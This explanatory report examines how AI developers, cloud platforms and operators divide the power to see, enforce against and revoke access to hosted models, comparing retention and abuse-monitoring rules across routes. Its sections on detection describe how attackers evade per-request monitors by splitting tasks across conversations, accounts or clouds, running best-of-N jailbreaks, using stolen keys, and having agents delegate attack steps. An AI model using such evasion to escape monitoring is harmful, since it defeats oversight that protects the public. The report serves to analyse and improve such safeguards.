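# Control over hosted AI models that reach users through clouds, resellers and third-party apps

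## What stands between an AI developer and the people who use its models?

Hosted access means using an artificial intelligence (AI) model that runs on a company's servers. Users send requests over the internet and receive the model's answers, but they never hold its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Companies that train models, called developers here, sell this kind of access; OpenAI and Anthropic are examples. A developer could instead publish the weights for anyone to download, but it would then have no reliable way to learn what people do with the model or to stop them.

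Hosting therefore looks like a way to sell a model and keep control over it. How well it works depends on who runs the servers and who deals with the user. A request may pass through a cloud company, another firm's app, or both before it reaches the model, and the developer may have no contact with the person who typed it.

### Structured access

Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access to AI Capabilities* (2022) argued for hosting AI models as a safety measure. Until then, debate about responsible publication had centred on which code and models to release. Shevlane argued that controlling the flow of information had limited effect, but that AI software is also a tool, which people can use remotely without having a copy. He used the term "structured access" for an arrangement in which outsiders use and study a system within limits that prevent leaks and misuse.

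Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Researchers studied copies that stayed in OpenAI's possession, and companies could build GPT-3 into their own products if OpenAI approved. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a plain-language summary of his paper, Shevlane explained how this gives a developer control. The developer writes rules for the model's use, monitors what people do with it, and cuts off those who break the rules. OpenAI, for instance, ruled out targeted political advertising.

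A developer that hosts its model can also withdraw it from everyone, or narrow what it may do. Shevlane saw this as an answer to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, nobody can reverse them. The developer can still react to bad news about a hosted model, which it can't do once copies are on other people's computers.

In the GPT-3 example, one company, OpenAI, wrote the rules, ran the servers, monitored the traffic and could cut off access. Shevlane was concerned that OpenAI also decided alone which uses to permit, and he suggested that a neutral third party, or eventually a government, might take over some of those decisions. A different problem arises when several companies each hold part of that control.

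Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to AI models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data protection*, in a copy from June 2026, a developer delivers its model to AWS, which copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it cannot read Bedrock's logs or customers' prompts and answers. Users still have no direct access to the weights, as Shevlane wanted, but AWS now has the working copy and does the monitoring that his argument relied on the developer to do.

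### The parties and the routes

A cloud platform is a cloud service that sells access to its own or other developers' models. The main ones are Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists all three as ways to reach its Claude models, alongside the company's own products. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* described Bedrock and Vertex as environments that Amazon and Google host and manage, and disclaimed Anthropic's responsibility for them.

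An operator is a business that builds a product or an internal tool on a hosted model and sets the model's instructions. The product it offers to its own users is a downstream app. Qonto, a European company that provides banking and bookkeeping to more than 600,000 businesses, is an operator. Anthropic's *How Qonto delegates financial admin for small businesses with Claude* describes agents in Qonto's app that draft invoices, prepare transfers and answer questions about past transactions. Qonto uses Claude, through Bedrock, for the hardest of this work.

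The end user is the person or program whose request finally reaches the model, here a freelancer asking Qonto's app about cash flow. One party can play both roles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, gives the example of a programmer who builds a Claude app and is its only user.

A reseller sells access to a model that somebody else supplies. The difference between a reseller and a platform where other companies sell their products is not always clear. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, the developer AI21 Labs sells its own models on Bedrock, while AWS hosts them. Businesses can also buy Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organisations, through AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for software. These sales are made openly, whereas an unauthorised reseller has no agreement with the developer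 or the cloud that allows it to sell.

A route is the path from an end user to a model. Someone who opens the Claude app takes the direct route. Qonto's engineers reach Claude through a cloud platform, and Qonto's customers reach it through a downstream app built on that platform. Those customers can also switch routes, because Qonto lets them connect their account data to Claude themselves. A customer who does so in the Claude app deals with Anthropic directly, perhaps to ask the same question about the same invoices.

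Brand names don't reliably show how a model reaches its users. AWS customers can use Claude through Bedrock or through a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS. Signing up for Claude Platform on AWS creates an organisation account at Anthropic tied to the customer's AWS account. AWS operates Bedrock, and Anthropic directs customers there if they need AWS to be the only company that processes their data.

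### Seeing, enforcing and cutting off

Most of the tools used to control hosted models are standard in cloud computing. An API key is a secret string of characters that a program attaches to each request so that the provider can identify and bill the customer. A cloud account is a customer's ongoing arrangement with a cloud company, through which it holds its keys, sets permissions and receives bills. Neither identifies the person sending a request, and anyone with a copy of a key can send requests in the account holder's name.

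An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* defined a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs and assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. Retention means storing prompts and answers after the model has replied; under zero data retention, the provider stores neither. A classifier can score a request as it passes through, so a provider may screen traffic even if no text is stored for people to review later.

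Control over a hosted model consists of three powers. The first is seeing the traffic, which means reading prompts and answers or having software read them. The second is enforcement, which means responding to a breach of the usage policy (the written rules on what people may use the model for) by blocking a request, warning a customer or demanding an explanation. The third is revocation, which means ending service for a key, an account, an app, a region or a whole model.

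A company can "have" one of these powers in the sense that it has the technical ability to use it, a right to use it under a contract or law, or a reason to use it. Companies often have some of these without the others. In June 2026, Anthropic wanted two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, withdrawn from Bedrock three days after they appeared there. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access for all users, citing a US government export control directive. Anthropic had the reason, and apparently the right, to end access, but AWS had the technical ability to do it. The two companies seem to have agreed about what to do, so the case is little guide to what happens when they disagree.

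AWS runs the servers, so it could pass customers' prompts to the developers whose models it hosts, and it has offered a setting that lets customers permit this. But in *Data retention*, as it stood in November 2026, AWS called that setting a legacy option and said it did not currently share content with model providers, so a customer's permission did not lead to any sharing.

Incentive is the hardest of these to observe from outside. A host that suspends a customer loses that customer's revenue, and in most cases the developer does too. Watching customers closely can also lose them sales. Sophie Cornay, who runs the business side of Qonto's AI Lab, said that a financial institution needs compliant providers and that security comes before performance. A route on which fewer companies can read the data is easier to sell to such a buyer. Anthropic steers regulated organisations towards Bedrock,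 where it will see less of what they do. There are good reasons for this, since banks and hospitals owe their customers confidentiality, but it means that a developer can have a commercial interest in seeing less of how its models are used.

### One question to a bank

Claude, for example, reaches customers of bunq, an online bank with 20 million users across Europe, through Amazon Bedrock and the bank's support assistant, Finn. *How bunq handles 97% of support with Amazon Bedrock*, by the bank's machine learning lead, Benjamin Kleppe, and AWS staff, describes the assistant's design.

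Suppose a customer of the bank bunq opens its app and asks why a payment to her landlord failed. She has logged in through bunq's own identity system, so the bank knows who she is. A coordinating program sends the question to one of a few main agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a task. That agent can call on more specialised agents, such as one that checks the transaction logs.

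When an agent needs Claude, bunq's software sends a prompt to Bedrock using bunq's credentials, so the customer needs no AWS account or API key. bunq decides what the prompt contains, which might be only the customer's question or might also include the bank's instructions, earlier parts of the conversation and lines from her payment history. The copy of Claude in AWS's accounts produces an answer, and bunq saves the exchange in its conversation history. The customer reads a reply from Finn, which need not mention Anthropic or Amazon.

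What each company could learn from this exchange, in principle, is as follows.

| Party | Customer's name | Account | Question and answer | Billing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bunq (operator) | Yes, from the log-in | Her bank account | Yes, with the history of the conversation | Its own bill from AWS |
| AWS (cloud platform) | Only if bunq puts it in the prompt | bunq's AWS account | Both pass through its servers | bunq's usage |
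| Anthropic (developer) | No | bunq, as a business customer | No | At most, bunq's volume of use |

Anthropic's row needs some explanation because the company has some direct dealings with bunq. An older copy of the terms for Claude on Bedrock shows a contract directly between Anthropic and the business that uses the service. The terms bind that business to Anthropic's usage policy and provide for AWS to send Anthropic usage volumes and notices of harmful content, without the content itself. As of October 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025), customers could start using most developers' models at once but had to submit a one-time usage form for Anthropic's. According to AWS's technical documentation, the form has fields for the company's name, website, industry, intended users and use cases, which a bank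 can fill in truthfully without identifying any account holders.

bunq's row looks complete, but a company that can read a conversation does not necessarily read it. Finn handles 97% of the bank's support activity. Kleppe's post gives the share that runs without any human involvement as over 82% in one passage and 70% in another, and Anthropic's *bunq builds intelligent banking assistant Finn with Claude* puts automated resolution at about 80%. On any of these figures, no employee takes part in most of the conversations. Anthropic expects as much of operators in general: in its constitution for Claude it notes that they often do not monitor conversations in real time.

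The written rules nevertheless make the operator responsible. Anthropic says that operators take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms when they accept its usage policies. AWS tells Bedrock customers that they are responsible for their own inputs, their end users' inputs, and the resulting outputs. Cornay, describing the effect from the operator's side, said that AI shifts responsibility without reducing it.

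Suppose a different account holder spends several evenings asking Finn to help word messages that impersonate a bank. AWS may notice. It wrote in the November 2026 version of *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that it may use automated mechanisms to find breaches of its own terms or a model provider's. But AWS would see the suspicious traffic as coming from bunq, its corporate customer, and could not tell which of 20 million people was responsible unless bunq had put a name in the prompt. AWS could stop that person by suspending bunq's access to a model or to Bedrock altogether, but all of bunq's other customers would lose Claude too.

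bunq could close that one person's account the same day, provided that it knew. Anthropic wrote the policy that the messages violate, and it can neither read them nor find their author.

A weak link is a point on a route where the party that can notice misuse is unable or unwilling to act on it. Companies can split this work without creating a weak link if the one that notices misuse tells the one that can act. On Bedrock, AWS does this by emailing the address on the customer's account, and it advises customers to have somebody monitor the inbox.

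## Who can see the prompts and answers on each route?

In the bunq example, AWS could read the customer's question, but Anthropic could not. If the bank had bought Claude through Microsoft, Anthropic's staff could have read whatever Anthropic's classifiers flagged, unless the bank had an exemption. If the bank had chosen an OpenAI model from Microsoft, Microsoft's staff could have read flagged text, but OpenAI could not.

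Who can see the prompts and answers depends mostly on which company runs the model. It also depends on whether that company stores the text after the model has answered, because nobody can later read text that wasn't kept. The companies rewrote their rules on both points during 2026, and their documents disagree in places.

### Direct from Anthropic

A developer that sells directly receives every prompt and produces every answer. Anthropic already stored conversations on its consumer plans, but some businesses had arranged zero data retention (ZDR). From 9 June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering businesses ZDR for Covered Models, which are the Mythos class, including the Fable models, and later models of similar ability. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (October 2026 copy) sets a 30-day storage period on every platform that offers these models. A business with ZDR has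 to turn on storage for a workspace, a subdivision of its account, before it can use a Covered Model there. Its other workspaces keep ZDR.

Anthropic says none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. If its automated systems flag something, one of a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that the reviewer cannot alter records the access. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* gave a two-year limit for some of the material.

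Since 1 September 2026, eligible businesses have again been able to use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention (ZDR). This arrangement lasts until Anthropic finishes a system that keeps the logs in customers' own cloud accounts. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the change as a retreat under pressure from enterprises and noted that OpenAI had adopted ZDR first. Ineligible businesses still have to accept 30-day data retention.

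### Anthropic's service, bought through a cloud

Claude Platform on AWS has the same rules as the direct route. Anthropic can see the prompts and answers, even though AWS makes the sale. Anthropic handles the stored data under the same controls, and customers can choose the same settings for each workspace.

Claude in Microsoft Foundry is similar. In April 2026 Microsoft told customers that Anthropic was the processor of their data, meaning the company that handles it for them. Microsoft supplied the address customers sent requests to, and gave Anthropic their contact details and volume of use. Microsoft wrote in June that it was the processor for other developers' models that it hosted itself in Foundry, and that it did not share prompts with those developers.

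Microsoft later began to offer a version of Claude hosted on Azure, its own cloud. Anthropic still operates the inference (running the model to produce answers), according to Microsoft's announcement. According to a November 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic processes the text on Azure and stores whatever it keeps there, including content its safety systems have flagged for its review. Classifier scores, identifiers, and usage and billing data go to Anthropic's systems outside Azure. The Fable and Mythos models are not available in this version and run only on Anthropic's infrastructure.

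Customers can therefore learn from the phrase "Hosted on Azure" where the text is, but little about who may read it. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that flagged content could leave Azure for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. By November, Anthropic said it stored such content on Azure, but its own staff still reviewed it. InfoQ also quoted a practitioner whose client, a big Dutch bank, did not allow Anthropic's models through Foundry because of how the service handled data.

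### OpenAI's models on Azure

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Azure itself. In May 2026 Microsoft promised customers that their prompts and answers were not available to OpenAI, and that the models on Azure did not interact with any service OpenAI operates. Microsoft is therefore responsible for all of the monitoring.

In July 2025, Microsoft explained how it checks prompts and answers for harmful use. Classifiers score them for the type and severity of harm. Other software analyzes the customer's pattern of use and gives a higher score to a large volume of severe content, or to conduct that seems deliberate, such as repeated attempts to jailbreak the model (to get around its safety rules). Microsoft may then sample the flagged text for review. Another AI model normally reviews the sample and stores nothing. A person reviews the text if that model's confidence is too low or the model is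 unavailable.

Human review requires a stored copy of the prompts and answers, which Microsoft keeps in the part of the world where the customer has set up its service. The document describing this storage gives no maximum period. Microsoft employees review individual requests from secured computers after a manager approves. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

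Some customers can opt out of most of this. Under "modified abuse monitoring", Microsoft neither stores text for human review nor lets its employees read it. This option is for customers who have highly confidential data or no right to let Microsoft read what they send, and they must apply and meet extra eligibility criteria. An approved customer can check that the exemption is working by confirming that the "ContentLogging" setting on its Azure account is set to "false".

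AI models can still review text automatically as it passes through an exempt account. If they find signs of severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask it to turn human review back on. But Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human review. Nobody at either company sees the text on these accounts, and nobody there can go back to it to check whether a flag was right. Neither document gives the number of customers with the exemption, so outsiders can't tell how much of the traffic it covers.

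### Amazon Bedrock

AWS changed its rules for Bedrock in June 2026 and reversed the most disputed part within three months.

At the beginning of June, AWS said that its abuse detection was fully automated, that no employee could read prompts or answers, and that Bedrock stored neither. AWS might still compile classifier metrics and share them with developers. However, its service terms of 1 June let it store prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, according to a comparison of the texts by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

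When Claude Fable 5 launched on 9 June, AWS's launch post said customers now had to opt into data sharing before they could use the model, through a setting named provider_data_share. TomAnthony's Hacker News post, *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic*, highlighted AWS's warning that data would then "leave AWS’s data and security boundary", and one commenter wondered what reason was left to use Bedrock. AWS also changed its service terms to state that customers who consented were instructing it to transfer content and metadata to Anthropic.

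AWS withdrew the model three days later because of the export control directive. Neither the launch post nor the terms show whether any traffic reached Anthropic in the meantime. A customer's permission to share data could remain in effect after the model it was given for was withdrawn, and InfoQ advised companies that had turned on sharing for a whole account to restore the old default.

In June, AWS's contract and documentation both provided for a transfer to Anthropic. Both changed on 1 September with Fable 5.1. AWS now required a different setting, aws_review, under which it stores the text and carries out the human review itself, and its service terms of the same date no longer provide for a transfer. ConductAtlas's summary of the change wrongly tells customers that they must still opt in to sending their content, but its side-by-side comparison of the texts shows that AWS deleted both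 sentences about this.

In a 4 November version of a page on its European documentation site, AWS said that it keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, that its staff may review what the classifiers flag, and that it does not share stored text with developers. For OpenAI's models, except those with published weights, it keeps only flagged traffic, also for up to 30 days, and analyses it automatically. AWS warns on the European site that services may vary by region, and a 3 June copy of the global page, which predates Fable 5, still describes the fully automated system. But the September announcement and the service terms are not specific to Europe, and both are consistent with the November rules, so those rules probably apply on Bedrock generally.

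One discrepancy remains, because AWS wrote in separate data retention documentation from October that it may review Fable traffic "on any request", not only traffic that a classifier has flagged.

According to the same documentation, a customer chooses how much storage and review to permit, and each model has a minimum. Bedrock refuses the request if the customer permits less than that minimum. Permitting more than a model requires has no effect. For instance, AWS stores no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8, whatever the customer chooses. AWS had promised in June that nothing would change for models it offered before Fable 5.

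Anthropic cannot read Fable traffic on Bedrock, but it can influence how AWS handles that traffic. AWS reviews text only for models whose developer requires human review as a condition of access. Anthropic also decides which customers are eligible for zero data retention (ZDR) on its models. If Anthropic requires review, it has to rely on AWS's staff to recognise misuse of its model.

### Google's Agent Platform

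Google also divides models into groups. Google Cloud wrote in November 2026 that, for ordinary Gemini models, it may log a customer's prompts if its classifiers detect suspicious activity. It keeps them for up to 90 days (the limit was 30 days in July 2025), and authorised employees may read them. Customers that have signed a Google Cloud Master Agreement, rather than accepting the online terms, are exempt from this logging by default, whereas Microsoft's customers have to apply for a comparable exemption.

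Google applies stricter rules to powerful models from other developers, which it calls "Advanced AI". These models include all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and of OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of every prompt and answer for up to 30 days, and its employees may assess whatever its systems flag. It stores the logs in the region the customer has chosen but does not encrypt them with the customer's keys, so the customer can't block Google's access to them by withdrawing a key. Some developers offer zero data retention for particular models, but a customer needs the developer's approval.

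Google by default exempts customers with a Master Agreement from human review when they use its own restricted model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive). It mentions no such exemption for their use of Claude Fable.

It is unclear what Anthropic receives on this route. Google says Anthropic requires customers who use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, but Anthropic says the stored data stays in Google's cloud. In August Google Cloud wrote that Google ran the automated tools that analyse the logs, but by November it had changed this to "Google and Model Providers".

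These statements could all be true if Anthropic's software examines the logs inside Google's cloud without copying them out, but neither company describes such an arrangement. Another possibility is that Google's sentence about sharing, which mentions only the two models released in June, is left over from their launch, when Anthropic was asking AWS's customers for the same thing.

Google also stores text for reasons unrelated to misuse. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* (October 2026 copy), Gemini models cache customers' data for up to 24 hours by default to respond faster. If a customer connects a model to Google Search, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days. If the customer connects it to Google Maps, Google keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. Customers cannot turn off the Search or Maps storage while using those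 features. To get zero data retention, a customer has to avoid both features and change several settings, in addition to getting an exemption from abuse monitoring.

### What a developer can learn without the text

On Bedrock, Anthropic depends on AWS for usage information. According to the comparison by ConductAtlas, AWS added a clause on metadata to its service terms on 15 June 2026. Some Anthropic products, such as the coding tool Claude Code, may embed metadata labels in requests. The clause allows AWS to tell Anthropic which labels are present, so that Anthropic can work out how much each product is used.

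Such a label might show that a request came from Claude Code, but not whether the user was repairing a payroll system or writing malware. Requests from a user's own program may carry no label. AWS says the clause is for product-level attribution, and the labels are of little use for finding misuse.

Request counts are more informative. If a regional insurer that normally sends a few thousand requests a day sends a million overnight, someone may have stolen its key, or the insurer may have started processing a backlog of old claims. Anthropic could compare the count with what the insurer wrote on its usage form, but would then have to ask the insurer what happened.

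Classifier scores are the most informative of the three because they reflect the text itself. If one account repeatedly gets high scores for cyberattacks, that is a reason to look at it more closely. AWS did not say whether the metrics it might share would identify individual customers, and totals for a whole model would not show which account was responsible. In Foundry, Anthropic receives its own classifiers' scores along with identifiers, and it can read the flagged text if the customer does not have ZDR.

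Even accurate scores leave a lot of doubt when misuse is rare. Suppose an account sends a million requests, 100 of them malicious, and a classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. The classifier will produce about 1,090 flags, of which only 90 are correct. A developer that sees only the total knows that something may be wrong, but can't tell which flags are correct. A security firm with no bad intentions could easily produce the same total.

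Text also shows how requests relate to each other. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A count would show a burst of traffic and the scores might show that much of it was suspicious, but a person or program has to compare the wording to recognise the variations as versions of one prompt. A developer that receives only totals can't do this, though the comparison may not require keeping the full text. Google's rules for its restricted Gemini model mention anonymised "shingles", which in computing usually means short overlapping pieces of a text that software can match to find near-copies.

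### The routes compared

The table gives the standard rules for each route. Companies keep less text from customers who have ZDR or another exemption. The last column gives the date of the company document each row is based on.

| Route and model | Text kept to look for misuse | Whose staff may read it | What reaches the developer | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct from Anthropic, Covered Models | All, 30 days, at Anthropic | Anthropic's, if flagged | All text | 23 October 2026 |
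| Claude Platform on AWS, Covered Models | All, 30 days, handled by Anthropic | Anthropic's, if flagged | All text | 23 October 2026 |
| Foundry, Claude hosted on Anthropic | All for Covered Models, 30 days | Anthropic's, if flagged | All text | 23 October 2026 (storage); 26 November 2026 (hosting) |
| Foundry, Claude hosted on Azure | Includes flagged text, on Azure; no period given | Anthropic's | Flagged text for review; scores, identifiers and usage data | 26 November 2026 |
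| Foundry, OpenAI models | Text for human review, in the customer's geography; no period given | Microsoft's, if flagged or part of a suspicious pattern | No text | 1 May 2026 |
| Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All, up to 30 days, at AWS | AWS's, if flagged | No text; AWS may share usage information | 4 November 2026 (text); 15 June 2026 (usage information) |
| Bedrock, Claude Opus 4.8 | None | Nobody's | No text; AWS may share usage information | 23 October 2026 (text); 15 June 2026 (usage information) |
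| Bedrock, OpenAI models without published weights | Flagged text, up to 30 days, at AWS | Nobody's; automated analysis only | No text; AWS may share usage information | 4 November 2026 (text); 15 June 2026 (usage information) |
| Google, ordinary Gemini models | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Google's | Google is the developer | 23 November 2026 |
| Google, Claude Fable and Mythos | All, up to 30 days, in Google's cloud | Google's, if flagged | Disputed: Google requires sharing with Anthropic for Fable 5 and Mythos 5; Anthropic says the data stays with Google | 23 November 2026 (Google); 23 October 2026 (Anthropic) |
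| Google, OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | All, up to 30 days, in Google's cloud | Google's, if flagged | Developers' automated tools may analyse the logs | 23 November 2026 |

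## Can misuse be detected if the traffic is not kept?

AWS stores no traffic from Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock, and some businesses have zero data retention (ZDR) on other routes. Software can still screen each request on its way to the model. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that this was not enough for their most capable models, because software can recognise some misuse only by comparing many requests. That requires someone to keep a record of earlier requests. The two companies at first disagreed about who should keep it, but both ended up offering customers the option to do so themselves.

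### What one request can show

A classifier that sees a single request can detect harm that is evident in the request itself, such as someone asking for a program that encrypts a hospital's files and displays a ransom demand. A chat app usually sends the earlier turns of a conversation along with each new question, so the classifier can read them together. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* described OpenAI's existing checks on zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers as working session by session.

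An attacker can get round such checks by starting a new conversation. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access and which security tools can spot it. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may show that the person is preparing a break-in.

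AI agents can split up a task in the same way. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic documented in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. One agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier monitoring one of the other agents might have picked up only a small technical job.

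Other kinds of misuse also leave little trace in any one request. Best-of-N jailbreaking produces a long series of refusals, each of which could be an honest misunderstanding. People who coordinate across accounts can divide the work so that even a full record of one account misses most of it. Requests sent with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* pointed out. The theft shows only when someone compares those requests with the real customer's normal use.

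A provider can find some of these without stored text. Request counts may be enough to expose a thief who uses a key heavily. But Houze's example involves only two short conversations, and their number and timing don't indicate misuse, so detection software needs information about the subject of both.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example shows how much a provider can gain by linking an account's requests. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, so the odds of misuse are 1 to 99,999. Suppose also that an account sends mildly suspicious requests, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an innocent customer to send each one. Under Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, each request multiplies the odds by three. After *n* requests, the odds are 3ⁿ to 99,999.

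| Linked requests seen | Odds of misuse | Probability of misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 3 to 99,999 | 0.003% |
| 5 | 243 to 99,999 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99,999 | 37% |

If a provider investigated every account that sent one such request, it would investigate about 33,000 innocent customers for every attacker. Among accounts with ten linked requests, more than one in three belongs to an attacker, which is enough to justify human review, though most of these customers are still innocent. If the attacker sends five of the ten requests through Bedrock and five through Google, each cloud provider would calculate only a 0.24% probability that the account belongs to an attacker, and probably neither would investigate.

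The calculation assumes that the requests are independent, meaning that among attackers, and separately among innocent customers, one suspicious request makes the next no more or less likely. But a security tester who asks one question about breaking into a network will probably ask nine more, so the later questions do little to distinguish the tester from an attacker. If the ten requests carried only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability of misuse would be about 0.03% instead of 37%. The calculation can also underestimate the probability, since two questions about the same company's software may be more suspicious together than multiplying their separate scores would suggest.

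Software that detects misuse should weigh innocent-looking requests as well as suspicious ones. A large company's account will produce ten mildly suspicious requests in a week by chance, so software that counts those and ignores thousands of ordinary ones will overestimate the danger. However, if the software does count ordinary requests, an attacker can send extra ones to seem less suspicious.

If the requests were independent, providers could record a running score for each account and discard the text. Two clouds that each had a score of 243 could multiply them to get 59,049, if they knew the same person was behind both accounts. The case for keeping text is strongest when the meaning of one request depends on another. A score from the first conversation in Houze's example would record that something was slightly suspicious, but not which company's software it concerned. Stored text also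 lets a provider search again when it learns of a new kind of attack.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic's 30-day storage rule for Covered Models, in force since 9 June 2026, overrode the zero data retention (ZDR) that some businesses already had. Anthropic argued that it can detect state-sponsored espionage and data extortion only when its classifiers can analyze many requests together. In September it added that some of the misuse it had seen involved business customers' stolen credentials, and that the most sophisticated misuse could span several sessions and accounts.

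The rule applies to particular models, wherever a customer gets them. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models* (copy from 24 November 2026), a model may qualify if its capabilities are a substantial step up from earlier models and create elevated risk if misused. By then the list had grown to six: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic did not impose a similar requirement on the latest version of Opus, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. A business with ZDR could therefore still use a recent Claude model without anyone storing its traffic to look for misuse.

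Anthropic has not explained why it chose 30 days. Help Net Security noted that the company argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" but did not claim that detection required 30 days. If an attacker waited five weeks between steps, the record of the first step would be deleted before the second. Storing traffic for longer would catch more such attacks, but it would also leave more confidential text for someone to steal or for a court to demand.

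Anthropic expected the rule to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. The report also acknowledged real risks to Anthropic's business, especially if competitors did not follow, but called the rule essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests. About a week later, OpenAI promised to keep offering zero data retention. The Next Web reported that The Wall Street Journal interpreted this as a bid for Anthropic's unhappy customers.

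Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 because of the rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, also declined to run its verified tests of Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Such questions lose their value if they leak, since a developer could then train a model on the answers. Anthropic had said it would not train on the stored data, but the foundation would have had to trust the company whose model it was testing. As a result, Anthropic lost some sales, and its customers went without an independent measurement of the model.

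### Two schemes for storing the text with the customer

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards on 1 September. Both systems automatically look for patterns across related requests and let the customer keep the prompts and answers. Both companies describe their systems as compatible with zero data retention (ZDR), but that term covers only what the provider keeps. Anthropic still requires customers to store their prompts and answers for 30 days.

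| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | On infrastructure the customer controls, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud storage, if it chooses |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who runs the analysis | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud on Bedrock and Google |
| Who receives a flag | The customer gets the full alert; OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer gets a report; Anthropic gets an alert |
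| Who reviews the text | The customer, which may share it with OpenAI | The customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Who can act | The customer and OpenAI | The customer; Anthropic's role is less clear |

Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, manage their own keys and rule out human review by Anthropic. A company could presumably let Anthropic store its text but allow only software to examine it.

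Software can't search encrypted text for signs of misuse without decrypting it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it. OpenAI's staff have no copy of the customer's keys, but software that OpenAI wrote must be able to read the text long enough to analyse it. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* adds that the company's systems can discard the data after analysis and keep only narrow signals about any abuse. The customer has to trust that the software does this and sends nothing else back.

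Some technical methods can make such a promise easier to check. Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, discussed two of these in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a summary of a talk. Confidential computing runs a program in an isolated part of the hardware, and remote attestation lets an outsider verify which program is running there. Tetali also listed unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its detection software to catch new attacks, and each change gives customers a new program to check. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that users of such systems still have to trust the hardware manufacturer and the abuse monitoring itself.

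### What reaches OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI said from the start that it would receive its own signal. When its software identifies a risk, OpenAI learns the category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to take enforcement action, but its staff still cannot open the text. ZDR has one exception, which predates the new scheme. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

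Anthropic was less clear. In September it said that flags would go directly to customers, whose own people would "take it from there", and that no Anthropic employee would need to review them. It did not mention any signal to Anthropic. In November Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, said that Anthropic also gets an alert but cannot access the related data, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*.

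The customer's version of the alert is called a Safety Case. Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, reported that it can contain the category of harm, the status of the case and the IDs of the flagged transcripts. The customer's security team looks up those transcripts in its own storage and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives what Abdullahi called "monitoring metadata". Neither article specifies what this includes, and an alert that did not identify the customer would be of little use for enforcement.

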